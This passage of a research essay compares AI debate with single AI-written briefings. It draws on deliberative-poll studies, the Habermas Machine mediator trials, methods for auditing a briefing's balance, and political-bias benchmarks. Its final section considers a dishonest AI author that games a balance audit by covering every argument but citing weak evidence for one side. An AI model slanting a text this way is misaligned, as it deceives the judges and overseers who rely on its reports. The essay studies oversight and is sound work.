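| Outcome | Individual deliberation | Public deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| All questions together | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Satisfaction with the session | 4 | 10 |
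| Feeling that one had learned or changed one's mind | 5 | 9 |
| Enthusiasm about the issue | 3 | 9 |
| Correct answers to factual questions | 7 | 4 |

People who worked through the material alone gained more than half as much overall as people who took part in public deliberation. Without the group that worked alone, the whole 5.8-point gain would have looked like an effect of discussion. People who worked alone did slightly better on factual knowledge, though the difference could be due to chance.

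Discussion had its clearest advantage in how people felt about the session and themselves, but people can enjoy a procedure, or believe it changed their minds, without making a better decision. Even the remaining 2.5 points may not all come from talking, because the discussions took 45 minutes to an hour, while the other two groups' surveys took only 10 to 20 minutes. Most participants (81%) were graduates, and 32 people who joined a discussion never completed the survey. The researchers weighted the data to make the groups comparable, but weighting can only correct for measured differences.

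### When the reading came first

A few studies attribute most of the effect of deliberation to information. O'Malley and colleagues describe two. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) questioned the 12 members of a citizens' jury after they heard the evidence and again after they discussed it, and found that the information phase had the larger effect. Andersen and Hansen (2007) studied a Danish deliberative poll about joining the euro. Opinions changed more in the three weeks between the first two interviews, when participants received the briefing, than over the weekend of discussion. Neither study had a control group.

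In both, the information also came first, so it could change people's minds before anything else did. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) shows why this matters. In that experiment, some people did an AI-guided reflection exercise before a group discussion. Their opinions moved by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale before the discussion and 0.55 during it. In the control group, opinions moved by 0.24 points before and 0.70 during. From start to finish, the two groups' opinions moved by almost the same amount, 0.73 and 0.79.

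The exercise made some of the change happen earlier but didn't increase the total. Measuring the same people after each stage therefore shows when their opinions changed, but not what would have happened if they had skipped a stage. A researcher who gives judges a briefing, records their verdicts and then shows them a debate will probably underestimate the debate's effect. Using separate groups for the briefing and the debate avoids this problem.

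### People who don't read and people who don't turn up

*Means, Motive, and Opportunity in Becoming Informed about Politics* (Esterling, Neblo and Lazer, 2011) reports an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers and gives the fullest account of what can go wrong. Twelve members of the US House of Representatives discussed immigration online with groups of their constituents. Each session had 35 minutes of questions to the member and 25 minutes of chat among the constituents. An information-only group got the same background reading as the discussion groups, and a control group got nothing.

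A week later, the researchers asked six factual questions that the reading had answered. They estimated that reading alone raised knowledge by 0.25 standard deviations over the control group, and reading plus a session by 0.61. As in Tanzania, reading alone produced about 40% of the combined gain.

People didn't get much of the extra knowledge from the sessions. They learned no more in sessions where somebody happened to mention the right answers. Esterling and colleagues concluded that meeting their representative had mainly led people to pay more attention to immigration outside the sessions. They cite earlier research suggesting that people seek more accurate information when they expect to answer to others for their views. If judges in an AI debate experiment expect to explain their verdicts, people who read the briefing should also expect to explain theirs.

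These estimates needed substantial statistical adjustment. Only 37% of people invited to a session took part. Of everyone the researchers asked to do the reading, 52% completed a short survey showing they had probably done it.

Suppose half the people in a city follow politics and would score 60% on a quiz about buses, while the other half would score 40%. The city sends one group a briefing that adds 10 points to the score of anyone who reads it, but only the people who follow politics read it. Those readers average 70%, while a control group with equal numbers of both kinds of people averages 50%. Comparing the two averages, the briefing would appear to add 20 points, twice its real effect on readers.

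The figure is 55% among everyone who was sent the briefing and 50% among everyone who wasn't, so a fair estimate of the effect of sending it is 5 points. If the briefing has no effect on people who don't read it, the effect on the half who did is 5 points divided by one half, or 10 points. Esterling and colleagues used a more cautious method, inferring how cooperative each person was from several tasks, such as whether they answered later surveys, and then comparing similarly cooperative people.

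Assignment rates need to allow for this behaviour. At the rates in this experiment, getting 200 people in each group would mean inviting about 540 to a session and asking about 385 to read. Esterling and colleagues also expected many people to do the reading and then miss their session. Of the people who said they could attend, they therefore assigned 72% to a session and only 11% to reading alone (*Appendix for Means, Motive, & Opportunity in Becoming Informed About Politics*). No-shows who had read the material added to the information-only group, which ended with 528 members although the researchers had assigned only about 390 people to it.

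This was economical, but it meant that many of the readers had passed up a discussion. An AI experiment can mostly avoid this problem, because judges can read a briefing or a debate transcript on a screen as soon as the computer assigns it. The experimenter can time the reading, as Minozzi and colleagues did, and ask a question or two about the content. Judges may still give up on a long debate more often than on a short briefing, so the analysis should include everyone assigned to each.

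### Where the comparison with AI debate fails

Citizens at a deliberative poll aren't competing with each other. Nobody assigns them a side or rewards them for winning, they can change their minds during the discussion, and a moderator keeps it civil. In most AI debate experiments, each debater has to defend an assigned answer to the end. Deliberative poll discussions are closer to the exchanges that AI mediators summarise for a group than to a debate.

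Citizens also speak, while the judge of an AI debate often only reads. A judge who reads a finished transcript alone has no one to answer to and no chance to raise objections, which makes them more like an information-only reader than a participant. If discussion works by making people put their views into words, or by giving them a reason to find out more, a debate transcript may do no better than a briefing of the same length.

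*Beyond Polarization* hints that such texts should include the reasons people hold each position. In groups that gave more reasons for their positions, what people said they supported was more closely linked to how their opinions changed. New information didn't strengthen this link in the same way. A briefing can give such reasons just as well as a debate can.

Deliberative polls do contain something like a debate, however. In New Haven, participants questioned panels of experts and advocates in the same sessions as their small-group discussions. The 0.313 shift on tax sharing therefore combines the effects of talking to neighbours and of listening to experts and advocates, and Farrar and colleagues couldn't tell how much came from each. A future poll could separate them by showing a recording of the panel to people who have read the briefing but don't join a discussion. If their opinions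 changed as much as the participants' did, the panel would be the likelier cause, and the results would be more relevant to debate.

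## What AI mediators show about a single shared text

An AI mediator reads what each member of a group thinks about a question and writes one text that all of them might endorse. These mediators are the best-tested case of a single AI writing for people who disagree. They provide some evidence on whether people would accept an AI-written briefing as fair, but much less on whether it would help them decide.

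### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known AI mediator, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people might reach agreement by exchanging reasons. The machine works like a human mediator who talks to each party privately and then makes a proposal.

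In the main trials, groups of up to five British residents spent about an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question:

1. Each person privately wrote an opinion, averaging 65 words.
2. A language model read all the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
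4. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes, held an election and kept the winner. It repeated this to produce several statements, which the participants then ranked themselves.
5. Each person privately wrote a critique of the top-ranked statement. The system used the critiques to write new statements, and the participants ranked those too.
6. Participants chose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

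The researchers had trained the writing model on statements that earlier participants rated highly, and the predicting model on those participants' rankings.

The election compares candidates two at a time, and a candidate that beats all the others wins. Suppose five residents rank three statements about buses: "make them free", "keep the fare but help poorer riders" and "make buses affordable and fund them properly". Two residents prefer "free", then "affordable", then "fare". Two prefer "fare", then "affordable", then "free". The fifth puts "affordable" first. "Affordable" beats each of the others by three votes to two, although only one resident ranks it first.

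### What the trials found

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Tessler and colleagues collected the data in 2023, with models that are now several generations old.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of about six and picked one member of each at random to write statements for the others. These mediators received some training and a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Since the human mediators were amateurs, the result doesn't show that the system would beat a professional.

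Another 155 people, who were not in the groups, rated the statements. They found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion than the amateurs'. But they saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising. In their abstract, Tessler and colleagues describe the AI's statements as more "unbiased", which seems to rest on the rating about the writer's own opinion. For a balanced briefing, the ratings for fair summary and minority views matter at least as much.

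Critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time, depending on the trial. They might have preferred it only because they had put in more work by then, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system used them for only some of the new statements, and people preferred the ones that used them. An author can therefore improve a text by answering objections even if the objectors never meet, which is one more reason to test a briefing that a critic has reviewed.

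The groups also became less divided. The researchers subtracted the share of members on one side of a question from the share on the other, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. This score rose by 6 to 9 points across the three main trials. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so an 8-point rise is equivalent to one person switching sides in one of every five groups.

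In the control experiment, 372 people rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their groups did not converge. This doesn't show that one shared text works better than hearing from both sides, because the control group also skipped the critiques and so spent less effort on each question. The opinions they read were also not much like a debate, since they were short paragraphs by members of the public who didn't reply to each other or try to win.

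The critiques may not explain the difference. In the experiment with human mediators, which also had no critiques, groups converged by a similar amount in the rounds where they preferred the human's statement. Perhaps any well-liked shared text has this effect, whoever writes it. But this analysis was exploratory, and groups that liked a statement may already have been closer to agreement.

Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Separate groups considered the same nine questions and tended to move in the same direction on five. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit didn't move. The same model wrote every group's statements, so a slant in them could have caused the shared movement. The researchers found no significant link between how far a group's statements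 leaned towards "yes" and how its opinions changed. The assembly had no expert testimony, and the system could not check facts. If several members had repeated the unsupported figure of 3,900 new jobs from free buses, it could have ended up in the group's statement.

### What happened to minority views

The researchers used a language model to place every opinion and statement on a line from "no" to "yes", then estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority's position. The first statements gave it a weight of 0.29, matching the minorities' average share of their groups (29%). The statements revised after the critiques gave it 0.36. If the minority were at 0 and the majority at 1, the first statement would be at 0.71 and the revised one at 0.64.

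This is good evidence that the system did not simply write for the majority. But it measures a statement's overall position, and a statement can move towards the minority by softening its conclusion without including any of the minority's arguments. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the result also holds only on average, so it guarantees nothing to the minority in any particular group.

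Larger groups may be harder to represent. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives. Every model was worse at representing the opinions of people who considered themselves in the minority. Nobody had selected these summaries for agreement, so someone writing a briefing from a large number of opinions could easily make the same mistake.

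### Later systems

Researchers have since tried other uses of AI in group decisions. In *Beyond Moderation*, people discussed politics with each other online and, between rounds, voted on consensus statements written by an AI, which also suggested what to discuss next. Participants preferred these conversations, and the effects were strongest among those who started with the most extreme views. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared an AI mediator with a human mediator and with no mediator in disputes between buyers and sellers.

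The Google DeepMind experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* gave the AI system a smaller role. All 1,173 participants read a neutral primer on a policy. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that only asked questions, some answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Participants then discussed the policy in groups of three. An AI judge scored about 62% of the chatbot groups' discussions above that of the median video group. The written questions made no detectable difference. The chatbot's benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed, and came partly from better justified arguments and more effort to find agreement.

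People who had all read the same fair text still argued better after someone questioned them about it. A judge with a briefing might also benefit from being questioned, without needing two debaters. But the experiment measured the quality of the discussion, and better discussion doesn't always lead to better decisions.

*Habermolt* (2026) uses AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that AI mediators save the mediator's time but not the participants', who still have to read, write and come back. But AI representatives may agree more readily than the people they stand for. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with an AI agent that started from the same answer. In the better-matched comparisons, the AI groups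 reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their agreement did not indicate whether they were right. The Habermas Machine also predicts what people will accept, but real participants then rank the results and can reject a bad prediction.

### A consensus statement is not a balanced briefing

A consensus statement is written so that as many members of a group as possible will endorse it, which gives its author a reason to leave out whatever divides the group. Suppose someone adds a fourth candidate to the bus election, a text that makes the best case for each side. When asked which statement they agree with, most residents would probably rank it below "affordable", because half of it makes the case against their view. If all five did so, it would lose to "affordable" by five votes to none, however useful it might be to someone undecided.

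The two kinds of text might look like this:

| Text | Free buses |
|---|---|
| Consensus statement | We want buses that everyone can afford and that the city can keep running. The fare should not stop people from getting to work or visiting someone who needs their help. Any change should come with reliable funding, and the city should look first at the riders who struggle most to pay. |
| Balanced briefing | Free buses would save New York's riders an estimated $873 million a year, and public money would have to replace the lost fares. Supporters argue that some people can't afford $3 every time they need to travel, and that a discount for poorer riders would miss those who never apply. Opponents argue that many riders can afford the fare, and that the same money would do more good if it went only to poorer riders or paid for more frequent buses. People who accept all of this may still disagree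 about whether everyone who uses the system should contribute to it. |

Supporters and opponents of free buses could both sign the consensus statement, and it might help them start negotiating. A council member voting on whether to abolish the fare would learn very little from it. The briefing would help more with that vote because it includes the strongest form of each disagreement, though few people would say it expresses their own view.

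Surveys after each round suggest that the Habermas Machine's statements accommodated a range of views. In 60% of cases, people said their view had not changed, yet in 67% of cases, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. These groups must overlap, so in at least a quarter of cases people preferred the group's statement without having changed their minds. Some may have thought it was better written, but it must also have been broad enough to include their views.

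The contrast is less sharp in practice than in the bus example. Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement can reflect a wide range of opinions, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the developers add that a mediator could write a statement of where the group agrees and where it still differs. That would be closer to a briefing. But they warn that aiming for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements.

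Other systems don't aim for a single point of agreement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) contrasts the Habermas Machine with Generative Social Choice, which produces several statements that together represent a group's different views. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes ArgumentBot, which adds arguments missing from a discussion. This is closer to what a briefing's author does, and it broadened the range of arguments even when people knew the bot was an AI.

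### What a mediator's success says about briefings

The Habermas Machine trials measured whether people endorsed a statement and whether their opinions converged. They didn't measure the quality of a decision, so the results don't show that a briefing would help a judge decide.

The readers had also written the opinions that went into the statement, so each could check whether it represented their own view. Someone reading a briefing on an unfamiliar subject can't do this, and may find it fair only because they don't notice what it leaves out.

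The trials show that many people will accept an AI-written text on a divisive subject. Participants in the main trials endorsed the group statements even though they knew an algorithm had written them. An experimenter therefore has little reason to expect judges to dismiss a briefing just because an AI system wrote it.

People who haven't tried such a system may be more reluctant. In a survey experiment, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, found an "AI penalty", meaning that people were less willing to take part in deliberation that used AI and expected it to be of lower quality. Most of Tessler and colleagues' participants had signed up through a website for paid online studies, so they were probably more comfortable with computers than the general public.

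Acceptance can also be a problem if people trust an AI author for the wrong reasons. In a letter to *Science*, described in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Cohen and Kugelberg argued that participants may have trusted the Habermas Machine because it seemed objective and because they misunderstood the choices behind its design. Sætra, a researcher in the ethics of technology, worries in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people who see AI as neutral will examine its statements less critically. If people rated the same briefing as fairer under an AI byline than under a human one, their ratings would partly reflect the byline, and the briefing would need a separate check for balance.

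### The critics and the developers' replies

Several critics deny that the procedure counts as deliberation. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, points out that participants write twice and evaluate statements twice, always alone, and never have to defend a view to someone who disagrees. Sætra adds that the trials didn't measure whether people came to respect or understand each other. The developers reply that privacy protects people from social pressure and that participants often reported learning about other views, but they accept that the procedure may do little to build trust. The critics' objection doesn't favour debate over a briefing, since the judge of an AI debate often reads alone too.

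Palomo Hernández also argues that the system treats agreement as the necessary result of deliberation, so a group can't conclude that its differences are irreconcilable. On this reading, Habermas thought that people should be open to agreement when they argue, not that they had to reach it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Volpe. The developers answer that a group can endorse a statement that records a settled disagreement, and that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The second point is reassuring about how the process felt, but the election still favours agreeable statements. A balanced briefing avoids this problem because it doesn't need anyone's agreement.

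Who controls the system is a more serious question for briefings. The researchers wrote example questions, used a language model to generate the trial questions from them, and then removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects that this let Google's staff and software set the political agenda, and that the company benefits if the public comes to see AI as good for democracy, but concedes that a group could use the system on its own questions. Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions aren't yet able to govern this kind of technology.

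The developers suggest showing participants how the system predicted their preferences, so that they can correct its mistakes. Readers of a briefing have no such predictions to correct, and its author chooses the facts as well as the wording. The safeguard also weakens as a mediator's group grows, because nobody can easily check a statement against 1,000 opinions. For large groups, the developers suggest having other AI systems criticise or debate the mediator's statement. People would still read a single text, and debate would be a way of checking it.

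## Writing the briefing and checking its balance

Since readers may not notice what a briefing leaves out, the experimenter has to look for gaps and slants before any judge sees the text. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that AI systems can be more or less neutral but never completely so. A realistic aim is a briefing whose remaining faults are small and documented.

### From a question to a frozen text

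The experimenter starts by choosing the question and the options. "Should the city make its buses free?" leaves open who would pay, so two readers may disagree only because one imagines a state grant and the other imagines fewer buses. Asking whether to abolish the $3 fare if the state replaces the revenue is clearer, but it leaves out the question of who pays, which is one of the main disagreements. Two options suit a two-sided debate, but adding a third, such as a discount for poorer riders, would be closer to the choice a city really faces. The wording should be plain. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reported that the company's models showed little bias on neutral questions but moderate bias on emotionally charged ones.

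The next step is to choose sources. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Design Challenges for a Multi-Perspective Search Engine*, built a system that grouped news articles by their position on a question and searched only a hand-picked list of trustworthy websites. Such a list keeps out unreliable material, but whoever compiles it can unintentionally exclude one side's best evidence. An open search is less likely to exclude that evidence but lets in more unreliable material. For a policy question, it is probably best to let supporters of each option nominate sources and then add independent ones. Neither side can then complain that the briefing's author never saw its best evidence, though the author still has to check the advocates' figures.

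Before drafting, the author lists every argument, the evidence for it and any known problem with that evidence, then merges duplicates. Chen and colleagues point out that "riding a bike costs less" and "taxis cost more" mean the same thing to someone choosing between the two. Similarly, "riders would save $873 million" and "free buses put money back in riders' pockets" are one argument, and counting them as two overstates the number of arguments for free buses. The author can also use the list later to measure how much the briefing covers, but a list compiled after drafting will tend to contain whatever the draft contains.

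The briefing can present one side and then the other, or it can go issue by issue. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, took the first approach and had GPT-5.4 write one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. This makes it obvious that both sides are covered. Organising by issue (cost, ridership, fairness) puts each claim next to the reply to it. That seems better when the briefing is compared with a debate, because otherwise only the debate would include replies.

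Committed supporters of each side then correct the draft. *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process. Four writers of different genders, races, religions and countries of residence wrote short neutral answers on contested topics. Usually two of the other writers read each draft and either approved it or commented on missing arguments and loaded words. Answers generally took one to three rounds of review, and more when the topic was personal to the writer.

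Some of those writers also asked friends or relatives with radically different views to explain themselves, which is closer to what a briefing needs. A diverse group may still include nobody who thinks bus riders should pay. Someone who does knows the strongest version of the argument and will notice a weak one. But supporters also want their side to win, so a reasonable rule is that they may rewrite their own side's case and dispute facts in the other side's, but may not have an opposing argument removed because they disagree with it. AI models could play the supporters more cheaply, but they may misrepresent fare supporters in the same way as the AI author.

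Some disputes will remain after the author revises the briefing. Hoffmann and colleagues dropped any answer that still lacked approval after two rounds of revision. An experimenter shouldn't copy this, because debate may help most on questions where the two sides can't even agree on a description. It is better to stop revising after a fixed number of rounds, keep the text and publish the outstanding objections.

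Last, the experimenter freezes the text and saves it with the sources, the argument list and the instructions given to the AI author. The experimenter must do this before anyone involved sees a debate transcript or a judge's verdict. Otherwise the author may borrow the debaters' best points, and the experiment will no longer show what a briefing can do alone.

### Three meanings of balance

Balance can mean equal space for each side, space in proportion to the evidence, or acceptance by both sides. These can conflict.

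In an invented example, nine out of ten sound studies found that free buses did not reduce car traffic. If a 200-word briefing gives each side 100 words, readers will probably conclude that the evidence is evenly split. A split of 180 words to 20, in proportion to the evidence, is much closer to the truth. Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which Hoffmann and colleagues adapted, also warns against giving "a false impression of parity".

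Acceptance is harder to apply here, because campaigners who expect less traffic may reject a text that gives their view 20 words. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, defends a version of this standard called maximum equal approval. People on each side judge whether an answer fairly includes their view, and the best answer is the one with the highest approval that is equal, as a percentage, on every side. Stray expects this to encourage accuracy too, since people who care about accuracy won't approve a text that omits important evidence. But that only works if the two sides roughly agree on which evidence is important. Stray's own hard case is the shape of the earth, where an AI system could normally leave out the arguments for a flat earth, but should include them for a reader who believes them or if an important policy depended on the answer. So someone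 has to decide which groups count before measuring their approval.

Studies can't establish whether a fetus has a right to life, so an author can't use evidence to decide how much space each side of the abortion debate gets. Equal space is more defensible than dividing it by the number of people who hold each view, which would give a moral argument less room for being unpopular.

Giving both sides equal space may not satisfy everyone. Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues, on a scale where 0.75 means "agree" with the statement "I approve of this AI response". Balanced answers averaged 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side, only a little below the 0.74 and 0.75 for answers that argued for the reader's own side. But on abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer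 than for one that took their side. The researchers think these readers objected to the other side appearing at all, which better wording wouldn't fix.

Some participants also complained that the AI had applied cost-benefit analysis to moral problems. A briefing on buses could draw the same complaint, because someone who believes that every rider has a duty to contribute won't recognise that belief in a line about lost revenue.

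The bus question is partly factual and partly moral, so the briefing needs more than one rule. The author can give factual claims space in proportion to the evidence and moral premises equal space, each in words its supporters would use. Acceptance works best as a check on the finished text, because an author who aimed for it directly might drift towards agreeable but empty text, as the Habermas Machine's elections can. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to using different rules. The experts consulted for the paper on AI news answers decided to classify each question first and apply different standards of neutrality to factual and moral ones.

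When Stray and colleagues asked whether an answer was "fair", agreement was at most 2 points lower for balanced answers than for answers on the reader's own side. People apparently find a text that argues for their side about as fair as a balanced one, so approval from one side is weak evidence that a briefing is balanced unless the other side approves too.

### Whether to say that an argument is weak

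In a debate, the "no" side can point out that nobody has given evidence for the 3,900 new jobs. If the briefing's author may not comment on weaknesses, they must either repeat the figure unchallenged or leave out one of the "yes" side's arguments without saying so. If they may comment, they start to do the judge's work. Readers may also rely too heavily on such comments, as some of Si and colleagues' participants seem to have done with ChatGPT's verdict.

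A workable rule is to state facts about an argument and leave out the author's opinions of its worth. The briefing can say "The corporation gave no evidence for this figure," which anyone can check, but it should leave out "The duty to pay is a weak argument," which is an opinion about values. The Oklahoma City example falls in between. The author can state that the 71% rise was on a streetcar and add that opponents doubt it would carry over to buses. This follows Wikipedia's policy of stating uncontested facts directly and attributing opinions to the people who hold them.

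A briefing can be slanted even if all its comments are accurate, if the author looks for faults on only one side. To prevent this, the author can ask the same questions about every argument, such as whether its source measured the effect or only predicted it, and report every failure. When the "no" side cites Kansas City, for example, the author would ask why the free-bus programme there ended. If one side's arguments fail more often, the briefing will criticise that side more, which is not a sign of bias.

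Nobody seems to have tested whether such comments inform judges or merely steer them. An experimenter with enough participants could use two briefings that are identical except for the comments. If debate beats only the briefing without comments, its advantage comes from pointing out faults, which a single author can also do.

### Training a model to be neutral

Hoffmann and colleagues trained PaLM 2, an older Google model, on their writers' work. The training set had only 300 answers, some deliberately one-sided, and human raters had scored each one for neutrality. The researchers then tested the model on new questions about the same topics.

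| Version of PaLM 2 | Neutral answers | Answers with supporting details | Oversimplified answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 56% | 37% |
| With added instructions | 81% | 37% | 58% |
| With added instructions and training | 99% | 85% | 8% |

Results on topics outside the training set were almost the same. In the middle row, instructions doubled the share of neutral answers but also made the answers less detailed, so simply asking a model for a balanced briefing is risky. Current models write far better than PaLM 2, but the author should still check that a neutral draft has enough detail to be useful.

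The 99% is also a weaker measure of balance than it looks. Another AI model did the scoring, although it agreed with the human labels 95% of the time. The standard was also far too low for a council member's briefing. One answer about the drinking age scored 4 out of 5 with only one reason on each side and no evidence for either.

### What even-handedness tests measure

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of political balance that uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as requests to argue for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy. An AI grader checks whether the model helps equally well with both. Scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%. In 2026, Anthropic reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Scores this close to the maximum make it hard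 to tell good models apart.

OpenAI's test uses about 500 questions to measure five kinds of bias in single answers. The most relevant kind for a briefing is asymmetric coverage, which means emphasising one perspective or omitting others. It was also among the three most common. Overall, OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. But the test excluded answers that used web search, and a briefing's author would normally have to search for sources.

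A model can treat both sides equally well by these measures and still write about them differently. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, give the example of a speech that "was received well" but "included several controversial claims". Swapping the clauses gives a different impression of the same facts. They gave models matching requests about paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and had an AI judge compare the tone and framing of the answers. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's test but only 38% on this one. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because socialism and capitalism are different enough that fair accounts of them needn't match.

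Phan and colleagues also trained a small open-weight model to be more consistent, which raised its score for tone and framing from 21% to 62%. The training rewarded answers that fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample. If one sample is more extreme than the other, the model learns a midpoint that leans toward the more extreme side.

None of this shows whether the answers are true. Wilde and colleagues scored neutrality and accuracy separately, and the results for GPT-5.5 show how much depends on the test:

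| What the test measures | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|
| Equal help with opposing requests (Anthropic's test, run by Phan and colleagues) | 90% |
| Similar tone and framing for paired subjects (Phan and colleagues) | 38% |
| Neutral answers to political questions (Wilde and colleagues) | 75% |
| Answers with no false claims (Wilde and colleagues) | 91% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did better on neutrality (82%) and cited the best sources of the four models tested, but it was less accurate, with only 59% of its answers free of false claims. Facts therefore need checking even when the sources are good and the tone is fair.

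Fact-checking matters more in long texts. About 0.85% of the claims in GPT-5.5's answers were false. If a briefing made 40 such claims and errors were independent, the chance that at least one was false would be 1 − 0.9915⁴⁰, or about 29%. Newer models may do better, but a person should still check every claim against its source. Even experts find this hard. Wilde and colleagues' fact-checkers agreed less often about accuracy than other experts did about neutrality, mainly because they differed over how strictly to read phrases such as "most states".

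AI graders also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one of them sounded neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. In Anthropic's main test, two AI graders agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The AI graders were more consistent than the people, but they could still be making the same mistakes as each other.

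None of these tests compares a text with a full list of the arguments it should contain, which is their biggest gap for this purpose. Most also define the sides as the American left and right, which may not match the sides of a particular question. Stray and colleagues found that opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the liberal–conservative divide. To check a bus briefing, an experimenter should therefore recruit supporters and opponents of free buses rather than Democrats and Republicans.

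### An audit of the free-bus briefing

Suppose the briefing is 600 words long, including 70 words of background that favours neither side. All the numbers here are invented. The experimenter audits the briefing before freezing it.

| Check | Free buses | Keep the fare |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments on the list | 12 | 10 |
| Arguments covered | 9 | 8 |
| Words | 240 | 290 |
| Supporters who say the briefing fairly includes their view | 74% | 58% |
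| Supporters who say this of a text arguing only for their side | 82% | 78% |

On a seven-point scale, people who read the briefing move an average of 0.4 points further towards keeping the fare than people who read something unrelated.

Coverage is similar, at 75% and 80%, but these percentages don't show which arguments are missing. Suppose one of the three missing arguments for free buses is that buses run faster when nobody stops to pay, and supporters consider it one of their best. The author should add it, even though the percentages were already close.

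The fare side has 55% of the words that belong to either side. If the extra words describe evidence about lost revenue, and the moral premises get equal room, this split is consistent with the rules above. The count is somewhat arbitrary, because a sentence about the $873 million could count for either side. Two people should sort the sentences separately and compare results.

The ratings suggest the opposite, since the side with more words is less satisfied. With 100 raters on each side, the 16-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is probably real but could be small. The last row of the table helps check whether fare supporters just distrust AI writing in general. Their approval falls by 20 points between a text for their own side and the briefing, while that of free-bus supporters falls by only 8, so something in the briefing itself is probably bothering fare supporters.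 Their comments might show that it treats paying the fare only as a source of money, when they see it as a duty. The briefing's author can rewrite that passage and test the new version on different people.

The briefing might still have been fair if both sides had given it low ratings. Stray cites the hostile media effect, a well-replicated finding that people see even careful, balanced news reports on very controversial topics as biased.

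### Why a shift in opinion doesn't prove bias

The 0.4-point shift towards keeping the fare may be a sign of bias, or readers may have changed their minds because they learned something relevant. A reader who had never thought about who would pay for the lost fares may become less keen on free buses after finding out, however fairly the briefing puts it. Stray makes the same point about an experiment in which conversations with AI models made people more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. Whether that was bias depends on why it happened. A model trained never to change anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments or argue against them.

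One way to look for the cause of a shift in readers' views is to reverse the order of the two sides. Suppose readers move 0.5 points towards the fare when its case comes last and 0.3 when it comes first. Order then explains a little of the shift, and the experimenter can freeze a version in each order and give each to half the judges.

The experimenter can also show a new group only a plain list of the briefing's facts, after supporters of both sides have agreed that each is accurate. If the list moves people by 0.3 points, compared with 0.4 for the full briefing, most of the shift doesn't depend on the briefing's wording. It could still come from the choice of facts, because the list has the same omissions as the briefing. So the experimenter should also add the missing argument about faster buses to the briefing and measure the shift again. If it drops to 0.2, omitting that argument caused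 about half of the original shift, which is much better evidence of bias than the shift alone.

If the average opinion didn't shift, that wouldn't prove the briefing was balanced either. A briefing that exaggerated both the savings for riders and the risk to the transit budget could leave the average unchanged.

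## When the briefing's author cannot be trusted

An audit works best on an author who is trying to be fair. A dishonest author can plan for it, for example by covering every listed argument for free buses in the right number of words but with the weakest evidence for each. Debate's supporters have their best case here, and it has four steps:

1. The judge can't check everything the author writes.
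2. The author can therefore mislead the judge, most easily by leaving something out.
3. In a debate, an opponent notices what is missing and gains by pointing it out.
4. The judge believes the opponent when the opponent is right.

If all four hold, a biased or dishonest author should do less damage in a debate than in a briefing.

The first step is hard to dispute. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of people who judge computer code but can't tell from reading it whether it will run. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed earlier work on simple ways of supervising AI and found that people had probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

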